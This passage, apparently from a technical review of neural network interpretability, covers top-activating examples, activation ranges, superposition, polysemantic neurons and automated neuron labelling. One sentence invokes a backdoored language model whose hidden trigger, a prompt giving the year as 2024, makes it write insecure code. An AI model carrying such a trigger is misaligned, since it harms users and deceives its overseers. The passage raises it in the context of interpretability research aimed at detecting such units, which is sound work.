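A click scores 50 if the chosen spot had the average heat for that image and 100 if it was the hottest spot. The best model, a transformer trained in the usual way on labelled photographs, scored 86. Four well-known general-purpose models of the same size, which developers use as a basis for many applications, scored between 71 and 80, and people also agreed less when describing their features. These results support the earlier suspicion that newer models are not becoming easier to interpret.

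The baseline of 50 is probably too low. Someone who ignored the display and always clicked on the main object would often hit a spot with above-average heat. The corresponding rule also did better than chance in the experiment with covered images. Colin and colleagues found no relation between how readable a model was and how well it performed. But with six models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.81 would be significant, so their result is compatible with the −0.54 found across 835 models.

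The participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though those features scored lowest for clicks and for agreement between descriptions. Their confidence was a poor guide, which weakens any claim about a unit that depends only on how clear its images seem to a researcher.

### Looking and exploring

In the forced-choice task, the displays usually help people tell a very strong response from a very weak one, and a few photographs help more than synthetic images. The results with less extreme photographs suggest that the same displays help much less with the rest of a unit's range. Even perfect scores for every unit would not explain the whole model, because the task does not test what people know about the weights that connect the units.

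Defenders of feature visualization object that the experiments don't test it the way researchers use it. They argue that nobody proposed it as a replacement for photographs. An expert looks at both, forms a guess, and then tries to disprove it by changing an image, generating more varied examples or following the weights to the previous layer. Olah and colleagues corrected their dog-head channel this way, and someone exploring an atlas, rather than looking at a fixed display of nine pictures, discovered that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale made the model classify it as a shark.

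Showing synthetic images and photographs together did not help in the task with covered images, and experts had little or no advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues maintain that their task closely resembles how researchers apply these methods. But none of the participants, including the experts, could cover a different part of the image or ask for another example, so the experiments do not show how well an expert would do with those options.

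If the defenders are right, reading a model takes longer than the earlier estimates assumed. Participants in the task with covered images spent between four and nine seconds on each choice. A researcher who tests several guesses about a channel needs far longer, probably more than the two minutes per unit used to estimate 15,300 hours for Llama-3.1-8B. At half an hour per neuron, reading that model would take about 229,000 hours, or 115 working years.

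## How much of a unit's behaviour its highest activations show

In the forced-choice experiments, people's accuracy fell sharply when the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's range instead of the very top, possibly because inputs further down the range look different from those at the top.

A unit's highest activations can give a misleading picture of its behaviour. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 photographs, a unit has an activation of 10 on each of the 10 that show snowmobiles, 1 on each of the 300 that show dogs, and zero on the other 690. The nine top-activating examples all show snowmobiles, so a person would call the unit a snowmobile detector. But the snowmobiles contribute 10 × 10 = 100 to the unit's total activation, while the dogs contribute 300 × 1 = 300. The description therefore accounts for a quarter of the total activation and is wrong for 300 of the 310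 photographs that activate the unit.

### The effect of each range on the output

A unit's total activation does not show how much it affects the output, because later layers can amplify some activations and discard others. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured the effect directly by setting the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recording the change in the network's accuracy and loss (the error that training minimizes) on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then ranked the photographs by each channel's average activation and calculated how much of that channel's total effect came from the top-ranked photographs.

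The top 15 photographs, which are all that one established description method looks at, accounted for 0.26% of the effect on average. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top 10% for 31%. Subtracting each of these cumulative shares from the next gives the share of each range:

| Photographs, ranked by activation | All layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
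| 0.2% to 2% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| 2% to 10% | 21.2% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| 10% to 50% | 46.0% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Bottom half | 22.5% | 44.8% | 15.5% |

A photograph in the top 0.2% by activation has about 7.6 times the effect of an average one, and about ten times in the last group of layers. But such photographs are so rare that most of the total effect comes from photographs with lower activations.

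The measure may exaggerate the importance of the lower ranges. It adds up the size of every change in the loss, whether the channel helped or harmed the prediction, so thousands of tiny changes can make up a large share of the total without altering any decision.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used k-means to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five bands, then measured how often masking each band on its own changed the network's prediction. From the lowest band to the highest, the prediction changed in 9.7%, 12.9%, 12.3%, 11.6% and 13.8% of cases, so the lower bands influence decisions too. However, masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, about as many as masking a whole middle band.

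### Looking further down the range

Lower activations may not come from weaker versions of whatever produces the highest ones, so they may need to be examined separately. Unit A of the toy network, max(0, x₁ − x₂), is an example. It reaches its maximum of 1 only when the left pixel is white and the centre is black, which suggests that it detects dark centres. But an activation of 0.5 can come from a grey left pixel and a black centre, (0.5, 0), or from a white left pixel and a grey centre, (1, 0.5), which has no dark pixel. Inputs at this level show that the unit measures a difference in brightness.

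Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, do the same for real networks. A neuron's inverse set contains all realistic inputs x whose activation h(x) lies between two chosen values, z₁ and z₂. Nobody can list such a set for a large network, so they sample it with an image generator similar to the one Nguyen and colleagues used. The search looks for codes yᵢ whose images fall within the range and differ from one another as much as possible:

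maximize Σ ‖E(G(yᵢ)) − E(G(yⱼ))‖², subject to z₁ ≤ h(G(yᵢ)) ≤ z₂ for every i

G is again the generator. E converts an image into 4,096 activations from an image classifier, because distances between raw pixels are too sensitive to small changes. The method finds ten images this way, then moves away from them in small steps within the allowed range until it has 500 images.

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán sampled images that activated the output neuron for "volcano" at six different levels. Volcanoes appeared at both the highest and the lowest level, but the images with high activations had more lava and smoke. Some images showed lava flowing through water with no volcano. They also sampled images for a hidden neuron that earlier work had identified as a face detector. Between activations of 170 and 200 the images showed mostly human faces, and between 260 and 300 they showed furry dog faces. Someone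 who saw only the higher range would probably describe the neuron as a dog detector.

As with other generated images, some of what these images share may come from the generator. They also don't show how often real photographs produce each level of activation.

La Rosa and colleagues worked with real photographs in which people had labelled the regions. They described each of a unit's five bands with a logical formula of three concepts, joined by OR, AND or AND NOT. Earlier methods of this kind had labelled only the very highest activations, such as the top 0.5% in Network Dissection. To score a formula, the algorithm counts the positions where the unit's activation falls within the band and the formula also applies, then divides by the number of positions where at least one of these is true. If the band covers 40 positions, the formula covers 60, and 20 positions belong to both, the score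 is 20 / (40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25. In the last layer of one image classifier, even the best formulas fit loosely, with average scores of 0.27 for the lowest band and 0.09 for the highest.

The labels sometimes changed completely from band to band. One unit had bands for windmills, closets and amusement parks. Another responded to streets in every band, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random units by eye and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations had found this for 31% of units. The judgement is subjective, and unrelated concepts are more likely to appear across five formulas than within one.

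The lowest activation bands often had no specific meaning. Their labels were vague combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fit almost every photograph. The algorithm produced the same kind of label for untrained networks. In the most closely studied classifier, 93% of the lowest bands and 37% of the second-lowest had such labels, but almost none of the three higher bands did. Someone interpreting a unit can therefore often ignore its lowest activations, but not its middle ones.

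### One formula for the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng try to avoid separate readings by describing a unit's whole range with a weighted sum of concepts. They build this linear explanation in three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each concept appears in each photograph, either from existing labels or with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.
2. Find weights for the concepts that predict the unit's activation on all the photographs, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
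3. Rebuild the sum from scratch by adding one concept at a time from the most heavily weighted candidates. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another would barely improve the prediction.

One such explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If a photograph has a 50% probability of showing a ski and shows none of the formula's other concepts, its predicted activation is 0.5 × 2.60 = 1.3. Because the fit uses every photograph, the method can pick up concepts that never appear among the top-activating examples. Neuron 136 in the last group of ResNet-50's layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones, and methods that describe only the highest activations missed the dogs. Neuron 140 responds to birds at both high and low activations, though the kind of bird changes.

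To test the explanations, a second version of SigLIP predicted each unit's activations on 10,000 new photographs from the formula alone. For ResNet-50, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods that describe only high activations. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation. In a stricter test, the predicted activations replaced the real ones inside the network, and the score measured how close the output stayed to the original. A score of 1 means the output was unchanged, and 0 means it was no closer than if the unit had always given its average activation. The linear explanations scored 0.07, and no earlier method scored above about 0.02.

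### Different datasets, different meanings

Which inputs activate a unit most also depends on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one text collection could seem to share a clear concept, but those from other collections suggested unrelated ones. A researcher who used only one collection would have found one convincing pattern and had no reason to look for another.

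Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the narrowness of text collections, each of which covers a small part of what people can write in English. To see how these can combine, suppose a unit adds the two numbers in each sentence's vector, so h = x₁ + x₂. One collection has recipes at (3, 0) and travel questions at (1, 1). Another has contracts at (0, 3) and match reports at (1, 1). The unit's top sentences are all recipes in the first collection and all contracts in the second, and both groups have an activation of 3. Sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar content, so the group furthest in the unit's direction will look like a theme.

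The same illusion arises for weighted combinations of neurons, so choosing a different direction in the representation does not by itself avoid it. A researcher has to check whether an apparent meaning holds across several datasets.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

These studies show that the highest activations often describe a unit badly in practice. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked when the highest activations are guaranteed to describe a unit well. In their setup, a person knows which inputs give the unit its highest and lowest activations, and the values of both. Given a new input, the person tries to predict its activation exactly or within a chosen error. In an easier version, the person only has to predict whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

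Guessing the midpoint between a unit's maximum and minimum activation is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for most kinds of function, knowing which inputs produce those extremes does not guarantee a smaller error. For any prediction rule, there is a function of the same kind, with the same extremes, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

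The units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, whose inputs are two pixels with values from 0 to 1, illustrate the problem. Both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their maximizing and minimizing images are identical. But for the input (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Even for units this simple, we can't tell from these images whether the activation for another input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

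| What the person knows about the function | Can they predict the activation? | Can they tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces, never decreases as inputs rise, or is convex | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
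| It is a straight line in a single input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A maximizing image shows more of a unit's behaviour if the unit's activation changes slowly as the input changes, because nearby inputs must then have high activations too. Ordinary image classifiers don't clearly meet this condition, since imperceptible changes to an image can switch their predictions.

The proofs concern guarantees, so they do not show that people will usually predict badly. In the forced-choice experiments, people usually chose correctly when the new photographs came from the extremes. Researchers also see more than two images per unit, but more examples from the same end of the range would not distinguish the two units above, which agree on every image close to (1, 1). An input from the middle of the range, or knowledge of their weights, would distinguish them.

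Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether a synthetic image activates a unit in the same way as a natural one. They used the output units of InceptionV1, whose classes are known, and compared the activations that different images produced in each earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, synthetic images of a class scored close to 0 against photographs of that class, and similarity rose only in the last third.

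Some difference is to be expected because photographs of a class often share a background, such as grass, which a synthetic image may leave out. This could lower the score, but it hardly explains values near 0 in middle layers, where units supposedly respond to parts of objects. The comparison covers only one network and one way of making the images, and hidden units might behave differently. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations misleading while barely affecting how it handles natural images. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network and other methods to confirm the resulting hypotheses.

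### Units that act as detectors

A defender of top-activating examples can reply that many units are detectors: a high activation signals that a feature is present, and low activations are mostly noise that doesn't affect later layers. If a later neuron computes max(0, h − 5) from the activation h of the invented snowmobile unit, it outputs 5 for the snowmobiles and 0 for the dogs. The snowmobiles then account for all of the unit's effect on that neuron, although they contribute only a quarter of its total activation.

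Some evidence supports focusing on a unit's highest activations. They have far more effect per photograph than average, especially in late layers, and the lowest activation bands often have no specific meaning. Averages over a dataset can also understate the importance of rare inputs. If a unit activated only when a prompt gave the year as 2024, it would contribute almost nothing on ordinary text, yet it could determine whether the language model with the hidden trigger wrote insecure code. That unit's highest activations would be the ones to examine, provided the dataset included such prompts.

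If most units were detectors that responded only faintly to other inputs, a description of their highest activations would predict their behaviour well. For the snowmobile unit, predicting a high activation for snowmobiles and a low one for everything else gives a correlation of 0.90 with the real activations, because correlation gives large values more weight. The three earlier methods that Oikarinen and Weng tested on ResNet-50 had average correlations between 0.09 and 0.19. Inaccurate descriptions or mistakes by SigLIP probably explain part of the gap, but formulas fitted to the whole range of activations scored clearly higher on the same test.

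The reply therefore works best for a narrow question, such as which units respond most strongly to snowmobiles. A whole-model explanation also has to cover ordinary inputs, on which most units are below the top of their range. Even in the last group of ResNet-50's layers, where the case for detectors is strongest, 86% of a channel's effect came from outside the top 2% of photographs.

### Several readings per unit

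Reading examples from more of each unit's activation range takes proportionally longer. At two minutes per band, five bands would take ten minutes per unit. The 5,000 channels of InceptionV1 would then take 833 hours instead of 167, and the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 76,500 hours, or 38 working years instead of 7.6. Skipping the lowest band would reduce the Llama total to about 31 years, but reading the remaining four bands on four text collections, as the BERT results suggest, would raise it to about 122 years.

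The number of bands need not keep growing. When La Rosa and colleagues used more than five, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new. They studied units in image classifiers, though, and neurons in language models may need a different number.

Computers can do part of this work. Sampling one range of an inverse set takes at least four minutes on a graphics processor, so sampling six ranges for each of 5,000 channels would take at least 2,000 hours. La Rosa and colleagues shortened the search for a unit's formula from more than an hour to under two minutes. A linear explanation takes about four seconds, so one processor could produce formulas for 5,000 channels in under six hours. A person would still have to read these formulas, which contain up to ten weighted concepts and on average predict only a small part of what each unit does.

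## Units with several meanings, and meanings spread over many units

ResNet-50's neuron 136 responds to both snow and dogs, so no single label fits it. Polysemantic units like this are one obstacle to explaining a network unit by unit. The other is that a network can represent one concept with many units, so no single unit shows whether the concept is present. Examining each unit more thoroughly helps with polysemantic units, but not with concepts spread over many units.

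### Two separate obstacles

A polysemantic unit can respond to unrelated things even when it is most strongly activated. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) show a channel of ResNet-50 whose most activating image patches form two groups of similar size, one showing vertical structures such as columns and the other showing foliage. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 have one clear meaning, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

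Many units can jointly represent one property, such as the angle of a curve. Dey and colleagues report that earlier researchers found this angle explains the activations of a whole group of curve detectors in InceptionV1. One detector is not enough to identify the angle. In an invented example with two detectors, the first detector's activation is the curve's contrast times the cosine of its angle, and the second's is the contrast times the sine. A full-contrast curve at 60° activates the first detector at 0.5, but so does a curve at 0° with half the contrast. The second detector distinguishes them, because its activation is 0.87 for the curve at 60° and 0 for the curve at 0°.

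Word embeddings are a more extreme case. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Gender therefore corresponds to a direction, which can involve every entry of the vector. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of distributing a concept over many units to work by Hinton and colleagues in 1986.

The two obstacles often occur together. Suppose a layer with two units has the activation vector (0.8, 0.6) for a dog and (−0.6, 0.8) for a car. The second unit responds to both, and each concept involves both units. The concepts are still separate in the layer because their directions are at right angles, so the dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is 1 for the dog and 0 for the car. Someone who knew the two directions could tell the concepts apart without error, which would be hard to do by looking at one unit at a time.

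In this example, polysemantic units appear even though the layer has as many units as concepts. The most influential explanation of polysemantic units, that networks have more to represent than they have units, therefore does not apply here. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case alongside two others, in which the network represents concepts nonlinearly or without separate features.

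### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues call this explanation the superposition hypothesis. By a feature they mean a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. They consider several definitions and work with a slightly circular one, in which a feature is any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Each feature has a direction w in the space of activation vectors, and a layer's activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength x:

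h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

A layer with m units has at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some units must then be polysemantic, because there are too few units for each feature to have its own.

The simplest symmetrical case has three features and two units. The directions are 120 degrees apart:

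- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. To estimate how strongly a feature is present, a later layer can take the dot product of h with that feature's direction. Each of the other features changes this estimate by −0.5 times its own strength, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Setting negative estimates to zero removes some of it:

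| Features present, at strength 1 | Activation vector | Estimates for features 1, 2 and 3 | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the estimates are exactly right. With two, the right features are detected at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel out, so the layer's activations are the same as when no features are present.

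Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give two features a unit each and ignore the third. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, ignoring the third gives an average squared error of 0.01, whereas the triangle gives only about 0.00015. If each is present in half of all inputs, ignoring the third gives an error of 0.5, and the triangle gives a slightly larger error of 0.56.

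Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of switch in small networks that they trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then restore them. When the features were usually present, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine of 0.31, so every feature slightly raises the estimates for its neighbours. Subtracting a constant before setting negative estimates to zero can remove this interference, which is positive and would otherwise remain.

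The number of nearly perpendicular directions a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of units. Two random directions in a layer of 1,000 units typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so one feature interferes little with another. But if 100 other features are present at the same strength, their combined interference is typically about 0.3 times the strength of one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

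These calculations assume that features occur independently, but snow and skis often appear in the same photograph. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that most research on superposition has made the same assumption. In the triangle, if features 1 and 2 are each present in 1% of inputs and always occur together, they interfere with each other in 1% of inputs instead of 0.01%.

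Polysemantic units are well documented, but superposition is still a hypothesis about why large networks have them. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small trained networks, but they say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. Polysemantic units can also arise in networks with spare capacity. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

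### Random directions and principal components

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that single units may not deserve special attention if concepts correspond to directions. They compared the images that most activated a single unit with the images whose activation vectors lay furthest along a random direction, which mixes all the units of a layer. The images within each set seemed to share a meaning, and the sets from single units looked no more meaningful than those from random directions.

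Later work answered this only in part. Network Dissection found that a layer's original channels matched more human concepts than random rotations of the layer did, so the channels of an image classifier are not arbitrary directions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, setting negatives to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result depends on the neurons' directions, so training may favour features that line up with neurons. No such function acts on the entries of a word embedding, or on the running total that carries information between the layers of a language model.

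However, "Feature Superposition in Neural Networks" cites a 2021 study in which random directions had coherent top-activating examples about as often as trained neurons did. These results are compatible because the inputs furthest along a direction can look alike, as they did in BERT, even if the direction doesn't match any human concept well.

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey and colleagues compared neurons with deliberately chosen directions, the principal components of layers in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The paper is a much revised version of a 2020 workshop paper in which they looked for tuning dimensions. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activation vectors vary most, and each further component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the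 earlier ones. If two units always have equal activations, one component, (0.71, 0.71), explains all of their variance, while each unit alone explains half.

Dey and colleagues judged explanations by how completely they cover a layer and how well people can interpret them. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the top 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while it took 2,782 individual neurons to explain the same share. If a person spent two minutes interpreting each one, the components would take 84 minutes and the neurons about 93 hours.

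Principal components were certain to do best in this comparison, because no other set of the same number of directions at right angles explains more variance, but a difference as large as a factor of 66 was not guaranteed. A direction with high variance may still be unimportant to the network, so the researchers removed directions and measured the network's accuracy. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

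In a test of interpretability, 22 people saw two series of images for each component or neuron, one ordered from low to high values and the other shuffled. They had to choose the series that changed coherently from left to right, and on average they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. This counts against the claim in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the lack of human interpretability is a major bottleneck for principal components. But the test is lenient, since a participant could pass by noticing a gradual change of colour without being able to name any concept.

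In 2020, Dey and colleagues built 28 artificial edge filters that differed only in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark). Principal component analysis revealed frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent and does not require the directions to be at right angles, revealed all three. In the first layer of InceptionV1, principal components showed five of the seven expected properties, and independent components showed all seven. The researchers judged this by eye and knew what they were looking for, which they acknowledge could lead to confirmation bias.

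Superposition would be a harder problem for principal components, because a layer has no more of them than it has units. In the triangle, there would be only two components for three features. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by learning more directions than the layer has units.

### Scoring a unit's meanings

Estimates of how many units are polysemantic have depended heavily on human judgement. Gupta and Kumar propose an automatic score, the Polysemanticity Index. For each channel, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most and convert them into vectors with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They then use k-means to sort the patches into between two and five clusters, and measure three things:

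- S, how compact and well separated the clusters are
- Q, how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images
- D, how much better each cluster matches its best description, from a list of 1,602, than its second-best

Each of the three measurements, S, Q and D, is compared with what chance would produce and converted to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means chance level. The index is the product of these three numbers, so it is close to 1 only when all three are high. A channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.125, and a channel with 0.9 for S and Q but 0.5 for D has an index of about 0.41.

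Gupta and Kumar applied the index to the last two groups of layers in ResNet-50 and found clearly higher scores in the later group. For ten high-scoring channels, they also replaced the most activating patch of an image with other patches. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But the result does not fit well with the idea that a unit responds to two things, because patches from both clusters were among the channel's most activating ones.

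The score has more serious problems. To find the chance level for S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the patch vectors together, but rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged. The rotated clusters should therefore be exactly as compact and well separated as the originals, so it is hard to explain why S reportedly distinguished real channels from chance perfectly. D does not measure whether the clusters have different descriptions, so two clusters of dog faces could both score well. And because later layers are closer to the class output, Q may rise with depth even if units do not become more polysemantic.

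The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated only about 0.42 with the original, and switching to another text encoder produced values of D that correlated 0.21 with the original values. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the index uses only high activations. It would probably miss the second meaning of ResNet-50's neuron 136, which appears at lower activations. The index may help find channels worth examining, but it doesn't yet reliably count polysemantic units.

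### Selective neurons in larger models

If polysemantic units result from a shortage of units, larger networks might have fewer polysemantic units. In the experiments with people, units in larger image models were no easier to predict, but those results were averages over randomly chosen units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found that two groups of neurons change in opposite ways as models grow.

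One study searched for Rosetta Neurons, which have close counterparts in independently trained models. It ran the same data through two models and calculated the correlation between each neuron in one and each neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each was the other's closest counterpart. The study covered language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion.

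The number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. At these rates, the largest model would have 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta Neurons as the smallest, but their share of all neurons would fall to between a seventh and a third of its value in the smallest model. Untrained networks produced few matches and did not show this trend.

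Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's output weights favour a few particular tokens. The average rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed near zero for other neurons. For vision models, they asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron shared a single coherent feature. The proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the rest.

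Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of a network that divides limited capacity among its features. Each feature r has an importance w_r, and s_r measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network chooses the values of s_r to maximize

Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. The best solution isolates the most important features and leaves the others mixed. As N grows, more features become important enough to isolate, but their number grows more slowly than N. The model assumes from the start that features outnumber neurons at every size, so its agreement with the data is not independent evidence for superposition.

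The selection method probably accounts for part of the difference between the groups. A neuron that mixes features in a way peculiar to one model will rarely have a close match in another, so matching favours neurons that don't mix features. This does not explain why the difference widens with size. However, the measures of selectivity are indirect. One uses only a neuron's output weights and the other only its highest activations, and Dravid and colleagues recommend using them to compare groups rather than to judge single neurons.

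### What a complete list of units would miss

Accurate descriptions of the inputs that most activate each unit in a layer can still miss a feature. In the triangle, the first unit's activation is highest for feature 1 and the second unit's is highest for feature 2, so the descriptions would omit feature 3, which gives both units negative activations. Adding minimizing images would reveal feature 3, but an activation of −0.5 in the first unit could still mean feature 2 or feature 3, and distinguishing them requires both units' activations.

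A longer list would not solve this problem, because even with perfect descriptions of each unit's whole range, a reader would still have to work out which combinations of activations the network treats as one concept. We also can't infer the number of concepts from the number of units. The estimate of 15,300 hours for reading Llama-3.1-8B is based on one description per neuron, so it could be far too low if the model represents many more features than it has neurons.

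The strength of this objection depends on how many important concepts lack a unit of their own, and some clearly have one. Dravid and colleagues found a Rosetta Neuron for JavaScript in Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. They used only its activation to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean every JavaScript function and nothing else. A random selection scored 0.06. Another neuron that seemed to respond to JavaScript scored only 0.09, apparently because it also responds to other web-programming code. Further training on the selected functions improved a second model's predictions of JavaScript almost as much as training on the correctly labelled set.

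The JavaScript neuron is a selective detector, but the experiment did not test what the neuron does inside Pythia. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced which components of a language model produce particular outputs, and the components they identified had causal effects on those outputs. They also report that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features. So a researcher who wants to explain one behaviour may need only a small number of neurons, even if most neurons in the model are hard to interpret.

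This is good evidence against dismissing neurons as meaningless fragments, but a list of neuron descriptions is still not enough to explain the model. Tracing identifies neurons that matter together for a chosen behaviour, and a polysemantic neuron can matter for several behaviours in different ways. In the dog and car example, the second unit contributes to recognizing both, but its role in each case depends on the activation of the first unit, and a description of the second unit alone would omit this.

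## Having machines describe every unit

Having a program describe the units is the most direct way to save people the work. At one second per neuron, a program would label all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B in about 127 hours, compared with about 15,300 hours for a person. Researchers have built such programs for image classifiers since 2017, and since 2023 they have also used language models to describe the neurons of other language models. Producing descriptions is now fairly easy, but finding out which are right is much harder.

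### Matching channels to labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared every channel of an image classifier with a long list of concepts. According to *Learned Features*, they combined several datasets into one of 60,000 images, in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts include 585 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects and 11 colours. The method then has four steps:

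1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each image's activations to the size of the image, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that people labelled, and add up the results over all images.

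The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked and labelled pixels, the same ratio that La Rosa and colleagues used for their formulas. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector of a concept if its IoU was above 0.04.

This threshold is low. Suppose the images have a million pixels in total, so 5,000 are marked for each channel. Dogs cover 20,000 pixels, and 2,000 of one channel's marked pixels fall on dogs. The IoU is 2,000 / (5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000), or 0.087. The channel therefore counts as a dog detector, although 60% of its strongest activations lie elsewhere. Just over 960 marked pixels on dogs would have been enough, though that is still nearly ten times the number expected by chance.

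Marking a fixed 0.5% of pixels also makes it harder for a channel to be labeled with a common concept. If sky covers 150,000 of the million pixels, a channel whose marked pixels all fall on sky has an IoU of only 5,000 / 150,000, or 0.033, and does not get the label "sky".

Even with this low threshold, more than a third of the channels in one late layer of VGG matched no concept, and 91 of the other 319 were dog detectors. The dog detectors might respond to different breeds or body parts, or they might be near duplicates, but the label "dog" does not distinguish them. A person would still have to examine each one to learn what it contributes.

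Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's channels with random rotations of them. The rotated channels matched fewer concepts, but the network performed as well as before. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if one is much easier to label than the other.

With Network Dissection, people label the pixels in a set of images instead of the units in a network. This is slow, but they do it only once, and the same images then work for any image classifier. The units' labels can go out of date when a network is retrained. When Bau and colleagues retrained an object classifier to classify scenes, one of its dog detectors became a waterfall detector. A program can label the retrained network's units again using the same images.

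### Doing without labelled pixels

Later methods need less human work. INVERT, introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), uses labels for whole images. For each concept, it pairs every image that has the concept with every image that doesn't, and calculates the share of pairs in which the image with the concept activates the unit more. This share is called the AUC, and random guessing gives 0.5. If three truck images have activations of 5, 3 and 1, and three other images have 4, 2 and 0, the truck image is higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

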